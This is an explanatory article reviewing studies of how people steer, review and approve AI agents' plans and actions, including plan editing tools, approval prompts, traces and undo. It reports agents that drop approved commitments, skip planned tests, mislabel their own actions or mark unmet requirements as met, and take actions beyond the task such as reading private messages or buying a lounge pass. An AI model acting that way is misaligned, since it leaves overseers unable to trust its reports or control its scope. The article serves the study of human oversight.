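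In a late 2024 trial, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. On a five-point scale, their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ reliably. The chat window had neither an editable plan nor the option to run one step at a time, so the trial cannot show which feature made steering easier.

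Users made 28 edits to the 86 steps they completed, and reassigned 15. In the laboratory they gave almost everything to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly for lack of time. When seven of them used Cocoa on their own projects for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, including close reading and working out their central ideas. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much people want to do themselves. Feng and colleagues also argue that an advance plan can save money and let people take over a risky step, such as one that needs a password, but they did not measure either benefit.

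Plover's figures are more dramatic. Of 26 tasks that the agent failed or only partly completed alone, 23 improved when a researcher stepped in, and 17 became complete successes. The researcher was the paper's first author, so this is close to the best anyone could do. Some tasks might also have improved without help. Venkatesan and colleagues started with 38 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in an earlier test, and Plover completed 12 of them unaided. A fair test would give the other 26 a second unaided attempt as well.

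### One plan, two repairs

These tools differ in how people tell the software what to change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies revisions by three choices. A person can describe a change in words or edit the plan directly. The change can apply to the whole plan or to a selected part. It can be a small edit, such as rewording a step or adding an arrow, or a compound edit that replaces several small ones, such as merging two steps or splitting one. The paper's prototype, AMBIPOM, offers all of these options on a plan drawn as a graph, with GPT-4o as the planner.

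Suppose the dispatcher sees that the six-step plan ignores closing times, and a garden centre on the list shuts at two. The plan needs a new step that looks up when each business closes. That step must get the addresses from step 1 and pass the closing times to step 4.

The dispatcher could comment on the whole plan: "Check when each business closes and allow for it when you choose the order." The planner reads all six steps and writes a new plan with seven. The added step uses the delivery list, and step 4 now needs closing times as well as driving times. Because the planner rewrites every step, it might also change parts that were fine, such as what the texts will say, so the dispatcher should look over all seven.

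The dispatcher could instead select step 4 and type "allow for closing times". AMBIPOM then sends the planner only that step, the comment, and the inputs and outputs that connect the step to the rest of the plan. The planner has to keep those connections as they are, which protects the other five steps but can leave step 4 without information it needs. Here, step 4 receives only driving times, which identify the stops by number. The planner can add an instruction to look up closing times, but it cannot draw a new arrow from step 1 to get the addresses. Without them, the revised step cannot find the closing times, even though it reads well and fits back into the graph.

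The dispatcher could avoid this by selecting steps 1 to 4 together, or draw the missing arrow by hand. Either way, they have to notice that the addresses are missing.

### Thirteen people with faulty plans

He and colleagues tested these tools on 13 people from an industry research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each person received eight questions with faulty plans, such as one for finding the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, and had to repair each plan and answer the question. For four questions, they had basic tools that let them comment on the whole plan and make small direct edits. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part and merge or split steps, by hand or automatically.

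The extra tools did not improve the plans, although He and colleagues had predicted that they would. People answered 71% of questions correctly with the basic tools and 63% with the full set, a difference of four questions out of 52. Their plans scored 2.90 out of 3 for completeness with the basic tools and 2.81 with the full set. These differences are too small to show that the extra tools did harm.

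The compound edits lowered the average rating for the mental effort of direct editing from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although tasks took about eight minutes either way. Seven of the 13 participants preferred automatic merging and splitting for changing a plan's structure. Nobody chose manual editing as their favourite method, but people kept using it for small repairs because they knew exactly what it would do. One participant compared asking for a rewrite of the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

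Most people combined the methods, describing a large change in words and then editing the details by hand. Ten of the 13 inspected and corrected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their corrections. People checked less carefully late in the sessions, which may be one reason easier editing did not lead to better answers.

### Why a local repair can break a plan

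He and colleagues studied the planner separately from its users by damaging 200 correct plans in controlled ways, producing 1,150 broken versions. They gave the planner a written instruction for each repair and compared its revision with the original plan. For the arithmetic problems, they also ran the revised plans to see whether they gave the right answer. Rewriting only the selected part left every other step unchanged, as the design guarantees.

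| Repair | Correct answers after rewriting the whole plan | Correct answers after rewriting the selected part |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% |
| All repairs | 84.0% | 54.5% |

Almost all of the gap comes from adding a step and merging parallel steps. Both edits can require new connections to the rest of the plan, as the closing-times repair did. Rewording a step usually doesn't change its connections, so the planner loses little by not seeing the other steps.

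Two variations tested by He and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, the planner could read the whole plan but still rewrote only the selected part, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.7%. Accuracy improved most on the repairs that had gone worst, though it remained well below that of a full rewrite. In the second, the planner could also alter the connections at the edge of the selected part. Accuracy fell to 18.7%, or 50.6% if the planner could see the whole plan. A planner with this freedom can rename or drop a result that an untouched step still needs. For example, step 4 might begin to produce a "schedule" while step 6 still needs a "route".

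Rewriting the whole plan was also less risky than the study's participants feared. For every type of repair, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged. But the plans were fairly short, and the instructions for whole-plan rewrites identified steps by number, which a hurried dispatcher might not do.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. When He and colleagues asked three models to plan the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty ones. Most faults were wrong links or mismatched inputs and outputs. GPT-5.4 then simulated a user giving feedback on the 51 faulty plans. For the 26 arithmetic plans among them, feedback on the whole plan led to 16 correct answers, and feedback on a selected part led to none. Selecting a part gave the simulated user more chances to go wrong, because it had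 to pick the faulty part as well as describe the repair.

A better planner would still struggle with the closing-times repair if the interface hid the addresses and didn't allow a new arrow. The tool should therefore let the planner read the whole plan, and warn the user when a step needs something that no earlier step produces. He et al. also recommend showing the user which steps and arrows a revision would change before they apply it.

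### Choosing a form

Chat text is enough when the plan is short and mistakes are easy to undo, or when users are still working out what they want. It is failing when users make the same correction twice or paste parts of the plan back into the chat to show what they mean.

An editable list suits work that runs mostly in order, especially when the person will do some of the steps. For open-ended work such as brainstorming, a few of Cocoa's users preferred to see one step at a time because each result changed what they wanted next. For literature reviews, which are more predictable, people liked having the full plan. The list isn't working well if steps often stop because someone deleted or changed a result they need, or if users keep rewriting steps only for the software to replace them.

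A graph is worth the space when the plan has branches and several steps share a result. It has to stay small, and one participant in the design work for *Graphionale* suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. Constant dragging and zooming suggests the graph is too large. If people edit the text in the boxes but never look at the arrows, they are using the graph as a list, and a list would be easier to read.

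However a plan is shown, rewriting a selected part works best for changes of wording, while adding a step or connection calls for revising the whole plan. A team can check whether its users choose well between the two by counting how often a plan fails to run right after someone rewrites part of it.

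## Reviewing a plan before it is carried out

Tools such as Magentic-UI wait for the user to accept a plan before their agents start work. How well this works as a safety check depends on how often people find a plan's faults by reading it, because users can correct only the faults they notice.

In 2024 the software company Atlassian tried a tool called HULA on its own engineers' work. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes how HULA read a task, such as a bug report, and drafted a plan that listed the files to change and the change to make in each. An engineer could edit the plan or ask for another, and HULA wrote the code once the engineer approved the plan.

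Engineers approved 433 of the 527 plans, or 82%. HULA then produced code for 376 tasks, but engineers sent only 95 of those changes to colleagues for review. Of these, 56 became part of Atlassian's code, or about one for every eight approved plans.

Some of those failures probably came from the coding rather than the plan, and approving a weak plan does little harm if the engineer intends to read the code anyway. Still, the engineers do not seem to have thought highly of the plans, since only 41% of survey respondents agreed that the plans matched the task description accurately. In an earlier trial on 369 finished Atlassian tasks, without human help, HULA found an average of 30% of the files that needed changing. The 82% approval rate reflects how readily engineers approved plans and is poor evidence that the plans were sound.

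### Six errands with an early agent

To measure whether people catch faults, researchers need plans whose faults they already know. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent was built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than today's, and worked in a simulation, so it moved no real money.

The experiment varied people's involvement in planning separately from their involvement in execution. About half of the participants could reword, add, delete or split steps in the plan before the agent started. The others had to accept the plan as it was. In each group, some people let the agent carry out the plan by itself, while others approved each action and could correct or replace it.

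He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to plans that covered the whole request and included every necessary detail. Three of the agent's drafts scored 5 and three were faulty. The last two columns of the table describe the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution.

| Task | Score of the draft | Average score after editing | People who trusted the draft | Correct results |
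|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% | 6% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The software turned each main step into a single action, but the draft put both transactions into one step, so the agent left one out. Only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the correct result, although a tutorial had explained the one-action limit and a button would split the step in two.

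Meanwhile, people damaged correct plans. When the agent carried out the plan by itself, editing lowered the share of correctly set alarms from 95% to 75%. The paper does not break down the harmful edits, but participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Deleting a step also removed everything listed beneath it. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may well have cut details the agent needed.

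Editing lowered the quality of the perfect plans by about 0.4 points on average and raised that of the currency plan by about as much. If every draft were one of these two kinds, inviting everyone to edit would raise average quality only when more than half of the drafts were faulty. On tasks this simple, current models produce faulty plans less than half the time, so routine editing now has fewer plans to improve and more that it could make worse.

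Involvement did not improve calibrated trust either. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when people trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a faulty one. All four groups averaged about 50%, which is what a person would score by trusting all six drafts. The measure is a little harsh, because it counts trust in the credit card plan as miscalibrated. That plan scored only 3 but worked 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The table shows that between 79% and 94% of people trusted each draft, while the rate of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

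He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they looked right. Each draft had numbered steps and sub-steps in a sensible order and covered most of the request. One participant left most of the drafts unchanged because "they looked fine".

The location of the faults probably mattered too. The draft plan included both currency transactions, and a reader had to know how the software handled a step to see that one would be lost. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent later chose an itinerary that did not match the request, which nobody could have found by reading the plan. Approving each action, however, raised the rate of correct results from 6% to 23%.

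People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than people who accepted them as drafted, and they felt less confident about the plans.

Even a perfect plan led to a wrong result about a third of the time, mostly because GPT-3.5-turbo filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A current model would make few of these mistakes. The findings about readers are probably less dated, but they have two weaknesses. The three faulty plans were for the three tasks rated riskier in a pilot study, so risk may explain part of the difference between faulty and perfect plans. The bonus for a good plan was also only five pence, which gave people little reason to read closely.

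### What ten more minutes of review bought

Professionals who use newer agents on their own work read plans quickly too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

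Careful reading would not have caught every problem. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared deep in another team's wiki, and the agent had overlooked it. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

Felder and colleagues designed their tool, Waypoint, partly to expose a plan's hidden assumptions. The agent must list them and label the evidence for each one: something it saw in the code, a claim from an outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. It must also state what it could not inspect, explain its main choices and the alternatives it rejected, and end each stage with criteria for success. A command or test checks most of these criteria, and the agent must leave the rest to a person.

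In the 2026 study, 16 developers reviewed plans for adding two features to an open-source bookmark manager: a trash folder for recovering deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one addition and an agent's built-in plan mode for the other. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

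| Measure | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Developers' requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| Of these, requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Of these, changes to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Of these, changes to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Accepted commitments carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
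| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Finished versions that passed the task's tests | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Developers sent plans back for revision 21 times with each tool. The extra time came from asking for more in each round. Some of the 83 comments did not identify a fault. Eight only approved part of a plan, and others requested features outside the task, such as showing how many days remain before an item in the trash is permanently deleted.

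A commitment here is a developer's request about behaviour, implementation or testing that was included in the accepted plan. In the built-in plan modes, agents dropped seven commitments, six of which concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked the agent to finish by comparing its work with every requirement, but the agent never did so, even though the step was in the accepted plan.

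Over 16 sessions, the longer reviews took about 157 extra minutes, and agents carried out 20 more of the developers' commitments. That is about eight minutes for each additional commitment, which is worthwhile if the commitment stops the software from losing someone's bookmarks but not if it settles a minor preference. The longer reviews may also account for only part of the increase. Waypoint has the agent check each criterion as it works and record the evidence, which could raise the completion rate however carefully anyone had read the plan. The checking and recording added about seven minutes to the average run and raised its cost from $3.29 to $4.15.

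The task's tests showed no benefit. All 32 finished versions passed, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan, so current agents needed no plan review for the behaviour the tests covered. But the tests did not cover the interface. One agent using a built-in plan mode passed them all even though it stopped after the server side and never built the planned web and mobile screens.

It is also unclear whether Waypoint helped the developers understand more. Of the 16 developers, 15 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a quiz about the code and the plan did not differ reliably between the tools. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The developers' trust and their willingness to let the agent proceed did increase.

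That could be an early sign of over-reliance, if a tidy list of assumptions reassures people whether or not the assumptions are true. It could also be sensible, since the Waypoint plans contained more tests and the agents followed them more closely. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant faults in some of the plans and count how many people still approved the faulty plans. Felder and colleagues did not do this. Their study shows that a better format draws more and better requests from reviewers, but not how many faults those reviewers would find.

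### Why developers treat the plan as the work

Some developers rely on the plan even after the agent has finished. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at the same large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Several of the developers assumed that if the plan looked good, the agent had followed it and the result was good too, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

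The habit has understandable causes. Agents produce a lot of code, and people read code more slowly when they did not write it. After each correction the developer has to reread everything, because the agent may have changed other parts. A plan is much shorter, and the developer has often put a lot of work into drafting it with the agent. One developer found that critiquing every step was "not scalable", and instead worked through a series of documents that ended in tasks the agent could "blindly follow". Few of the 17 developers watched their agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as a necessary response to having too much to check, rather than laziness.

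In the two sets of interviews, some developers skim the plan because they will read the code later, and others skim the code because they have already read the plan. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely reviewed finished code for this reason. Either habit is defensible if the same person does the other check properly. But if one person on a team approves the plans and another reviews the code, each may be relying on the other's check, and both can miss a fault.

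### How agents depart from plans

Reviewers could safely read the plan instead of the work if agents reliably followed their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported problems in real software. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small, which are well behind the best current models. Its standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. In other runs, the researchers removed the plan, changed it or repeated it at intervals.

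They measured how closely an agent followed its plan by combining three fractions:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that the agent carries out at all
- order, the share of planned phases that it begins in the right sequence
- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases that are either in the plan or in the agent's work

The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a low value for any of them pulls it down. Suppose the courier firm's agent has a six-step plan. It skips the step that looks up closed roads, does the other five in order, and adds one of its own, such as moving a delivery to tomorrow. Coverage and order are both 5/6 and fidelity is 6/7, so the score is 0.84. The measure is useful for comparing agents over many runs, but it treats every step as equally important, so this run scores fairly well even though it may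 send the van to a closed bridge.

All four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems. Devstral-small tended to write that test before the fix even when its plan put the fix first. Without any plan, the agents still followed parts of the standard one, which suggests they rely partly on patterns learned in training. Liu and colleagues also suspected that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate after it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate for every model.

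Departing from a plan is sometimes the right decision. A test that reproduces a bug is hard to write, and agents occasionally succeeded by skipping it after a faulty test had kept them from making progress. But agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply when the researchers removed the final testing phase. The deleted steps in the errands experiment therefore look more worrying, because removing a dull check from a plan may leave the agent worse off than if it had no plan.

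These plans were general instructions that no user had approved, so agents might follow a plan more closely after a person has edited it. The bookmark study is closer to that situation and used much newer models, but its agents still dropped seven of the 18 commitments that developers had added in the built-in plan modes. These numbers are small and come from two tasks, but they show that approval does not guarantee execution, even with a good agent.

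### What to read first

People review selectively whatever the interface, so it makes sense to decide in advance what they should read. The studies above suggest reviewing the assumptions first, then the irreversible steps, and then how people will tell whether the plan worked. None of the studies tested this whole sequence, but each part addresses a failure seen in at least one of them.

The dispatcher's six-step plan for the closed bridge ends with the agent sending out the new route and texting the customers. Assumptions come first because a false one can spoil every later step, even though the steps may look sensible. The software could list the assumptions like this.

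| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve parcels are still in the van | Driver's scanner, ten minutes ago | The van makes a needless stop |
| The pharmacy shuts at three | Customer record, last year | The medicine may arrive too late |
| Driving times allow for diverted traffic | None | Every arrival time is too early |

The dispatcher should begin where the evidence is weak and a mistake would matter. Here that means checking live traffic and phoning the pharmacy, which takes a few minutes, while the parcels can wait. Then they should ask what the list leaves out, because the agent cannot list something it has no information about, such as a street market that closes a road every Thursday.

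The next steps to review are those that nobody can undo. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide to using agents in its task-tracking software, recommends requiring approval for actions that users cannot cleanly reverse. This is a vendor's advice rather than a research finding, but it would also reduce the frequent confirmations that lead people to press Enter automatically. The first five steps of the dispatcher's plan only gather information and prepare drafts, so the agent can redo them if something is wrong. The sixth sends twelve customers texts that nobody can unsend.

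The dispatcher can therefore let the first five steps run and approve the sixth separately, after seeing the actual route and texts. This second check can catch a fault like the one in the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent carried it out wrongly. Some participants in that experiment wanted to work this way, planning and testing before they returned to the plan. He and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could simulate the run first, so that people can see the result before deciding whether to step in.

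The draft still lacks a way to tell whether the plan has worked, so the dispatcher adds two criteria. The driver must confirm the new route within five minutes, and the van's expected arrival at the pharmacy must stay before a quarter to three. If either fails, the software alerts the dispatcher, who still has time to phone the pharmacy. Both criteria can be checked with a yes or no, without relying on the agent's own account of its work. The agent should also report any step it skipped, added or changed, since the dispatcher can't assume it followed the plan.

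After that, the dispatcher should change another step only if they can name what is wrong with it. A step that looks wordy may contain a detail the agent needs. If a step's purpose is unclear, asking the agent about it is safer than deleting it.

A small job that is easy to reverse, such as swapping two ordinary parcels, does not need this review. Several practitioners in the Waypoint interviews sent small changes straight to the agent because planning would only have slowed them down. For larger jobs, Felder and colleagues recommend that software ask for approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. For example, if the police reopen the bridge before the texts go out, the van no longer needs the detour the dispatcher approved, and the agent should stop and ask.

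## Checking the work after a plan has been carried out

Suppose the dispatcher approves the new route and the twelve texts, and a minute later the agent reports that it has sent them. The plan was sound and the messages read well, but the driver's tablet has lost its connection and still shows the old order of stops. The dispatcher's screen doesn't show the problem. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that the available checks do not reveal.

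### How a sound plan goes wrong

An agent can choose the right step and still make a mistake in carrying it out. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking a trip. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and what it did. In one case the activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the list would have missed the error.

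A plan also leaves small decisions open, and the agent makes them as it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three jobs at once with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype whose agents browse the web. One job was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed, and none of those three reached the correct figure.

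People who do a job themselves run into such gaps. Anyone searching for the youth price would know they had not found it. The pilots who drew their own routes around the storm had a similar advantage. Someone who reads the finished answer sees a total that already includes the guess, and has to work out which number to doubt. Over months, people who stop doing the work may also lose some of the skill they need to judge it.

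### Faults that passed the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people find silent defects. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python asked a coding agent to write six short functions. The researchers controlled the agent's first answer. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it visibly failed the supplied checks, with a comment explaining why. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

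In the first round of three tasks, people fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). In the second round, after seeing how their solutions had really performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they were more likely to recognise a defect. They had also had practice by then, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People whose agent has been right for a month have had no such warning, so the first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary work.

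In the Billing task, the function had to total each member's charges. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge is left out. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it left them out too. The invented amounts below show which tests can reveal the mistake.

| Charges in the test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved £40 | £40 | £40 |
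| Approved £40, cancelled £15 | £40 | £40 |
| Approved £40, refunded £40 | £0 | £40 |

The faulty code gave the right answer for the supplied example, as it did for the first two rows. Running it again on the same input could only produce the same answer. Asking the agent to "check the code" adds little unless its check happens to cover refunds. A charge with an equal refund is a good test because correct and faulty code must give different results for it.

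Nine of the 12 people who encountered the refund defect fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed the defect in Conflicts, a function that merges overlapping class bookings. The function also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten in the same room. Most people know how a refund should change a bill, but fewer think to test back-to-back classes. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

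Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
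| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested a particular requirement. Rerunning the same example more often would not have helped them.

### Feeling careful and finding errors

People's confidence gave almost no warning of failure. When they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, the average was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they had fixed the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the rating was 4 or 5.

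People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people didn't reveal who had checked more thoroughly, perhaps because people use the scale differently. A manager therefore can't identify careful reviewers with a survey, but a reviewer who feels they have checked less than usual has good reason to check again.

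Extra checking time helps when people spend it on a test that can reveal the defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that reviewers should simply take longer. People also spent more time on Conflicts than on Billing (8.7 minutes against 6.1), yet they fixed far fewer defects in Conflicts.

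Skill in Python seemed to help more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the 9.1% comes from only six people. It is also far below the 39% of silent defects that people fixed before the visible failure in their round. If alertness had only faded, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

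### Showing people what the agent did

Most agents keep a trace, a record of their steps that the user can read afterwards. Magentic-UI's trace includes text and screenshots, and many participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found it wordy and repetitive. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

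In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three shorter displays that the researchers had prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations suggest another reason, since those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Sensible steps are evidence of a good plan, but the agent may still have read the wrong price while carrying it out.

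The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
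| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new display, people made two more correct judgements out of 48, which is not a meaningful gain in accuracy. They also caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants that could be chance. The confidence ratings are more worrying, because with the new display people felt as sure after accepting a wrong answer as after accepting a right one. With the ordinary trace, they felt less sure after accepting a wrong answer, so their doubts were worth acting on.

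Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even when the agent was mistaken. A tick would be more useful if it depended on evidence from outside the agent's own account, which Waypoint's evidence records are meant to provide.

### Approving actions as the agent works

Software can also pause partway through a job so the user can check its work. Each check takes time on every run but saves time only when something has gone wrong. Suppose a job has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance of an error in the first five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A check after step five can keep the agent from building on a mistake for another 100 seconds, so it saves 41 seconds on average. That is worth a ten-second check. If the agent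 gets 99% of steps right, the same check saves only about five seconds on average, which is less time than it takes.

Zhou and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation to decide where to place checks in jobs of 8 to 16 steps. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing these jobs. Average time fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with the extra checks, which 81% of participants preferred. These checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but added a little when it came late. The calculation counts only time, but even a very reliable agent may need to stop before an action that could do lasting harm.

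Having an agent stop for approval only helps if people look at what they are approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files that hold passwords. Reviewing the code later may not reveal such actions, and only 20% of developers said they logged or audited them. The survey relies on self-reports, and quick approval is sometimes reasonable, such as when a command is familiar and harmless.

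Some approval requests give people little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

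People also learn to dismiss approval requests that appear often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. A tool that stops asking after ten quick approvals could therefore be responding to the user's tiredness rather than their consent.

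Fewer prompts may not be enough to fix this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so there was no sign that fewer prompts led to closer scrutiny.

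A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when the agent asked to do something beyond the task, they agreed two-thirds of the time. All three groups reported feeling in control. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome, since most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. The session was also too short to produce much fatigue.

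Wu and colleagues offer four hypotheses about approval, none of which their survey tested. They propose that people would review requests more closely, and decide better, if each request included a preview of its effects. They expect people who watch the agent's output more closely to pay less attention to its requests, and attention to fall as requests accumulate. Finally, they suggest that the demands of supervision lead developers to approve code they don't fully understand. The first hypothesis matters most to a designer, but given the result of the new trace display, a clearer preview might raise confidence without improving decisions.

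### What undo can repair

Wu and colleagues recommend that software carry out low-risk actions without approval, require approval for risky ones, and never allow certain others. To sort actions this way, a designer has to know how fully someone could repair a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes between effects that software can reverse exactly, effects that people can only compensate for, effects that are difficult to recover from, and irreversible effects.

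An undo button doesn't show which of these applies. Exact restoration requires a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a tested way to do so. It must also preserve any later work, and it can't cover irreversible effects outside the system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example that reverting a file does not retract a release that has already gone out. At the courier firm, rules based on what people could repair might look like this.

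| Action | If it is a mistake | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder stops in a draft route | The software restores the old order | Go ahead |
| Text a customer a new arrival time | A second text corrects it, but the customer may have gone out | Show the text first |
| Move the medicine to tomorrow's van | A patient may go without it tonight | Ask, and name that risk |
| Delete delivery records that have no backup | Nobody can recover them | Never allow |

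Users can also limit the permission they give an agent. People in *Options, Not Clicks* granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it was limited to something like one folder or one company's email addresses. The dispatcher could let the agent send routine updates to today's twelve customers but require it to ask before contacting anyone else. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown to let the user cancel. These designs are reasonable, but *Can You Undo It?* acknowledges that its evidence does not show less harm in real use.

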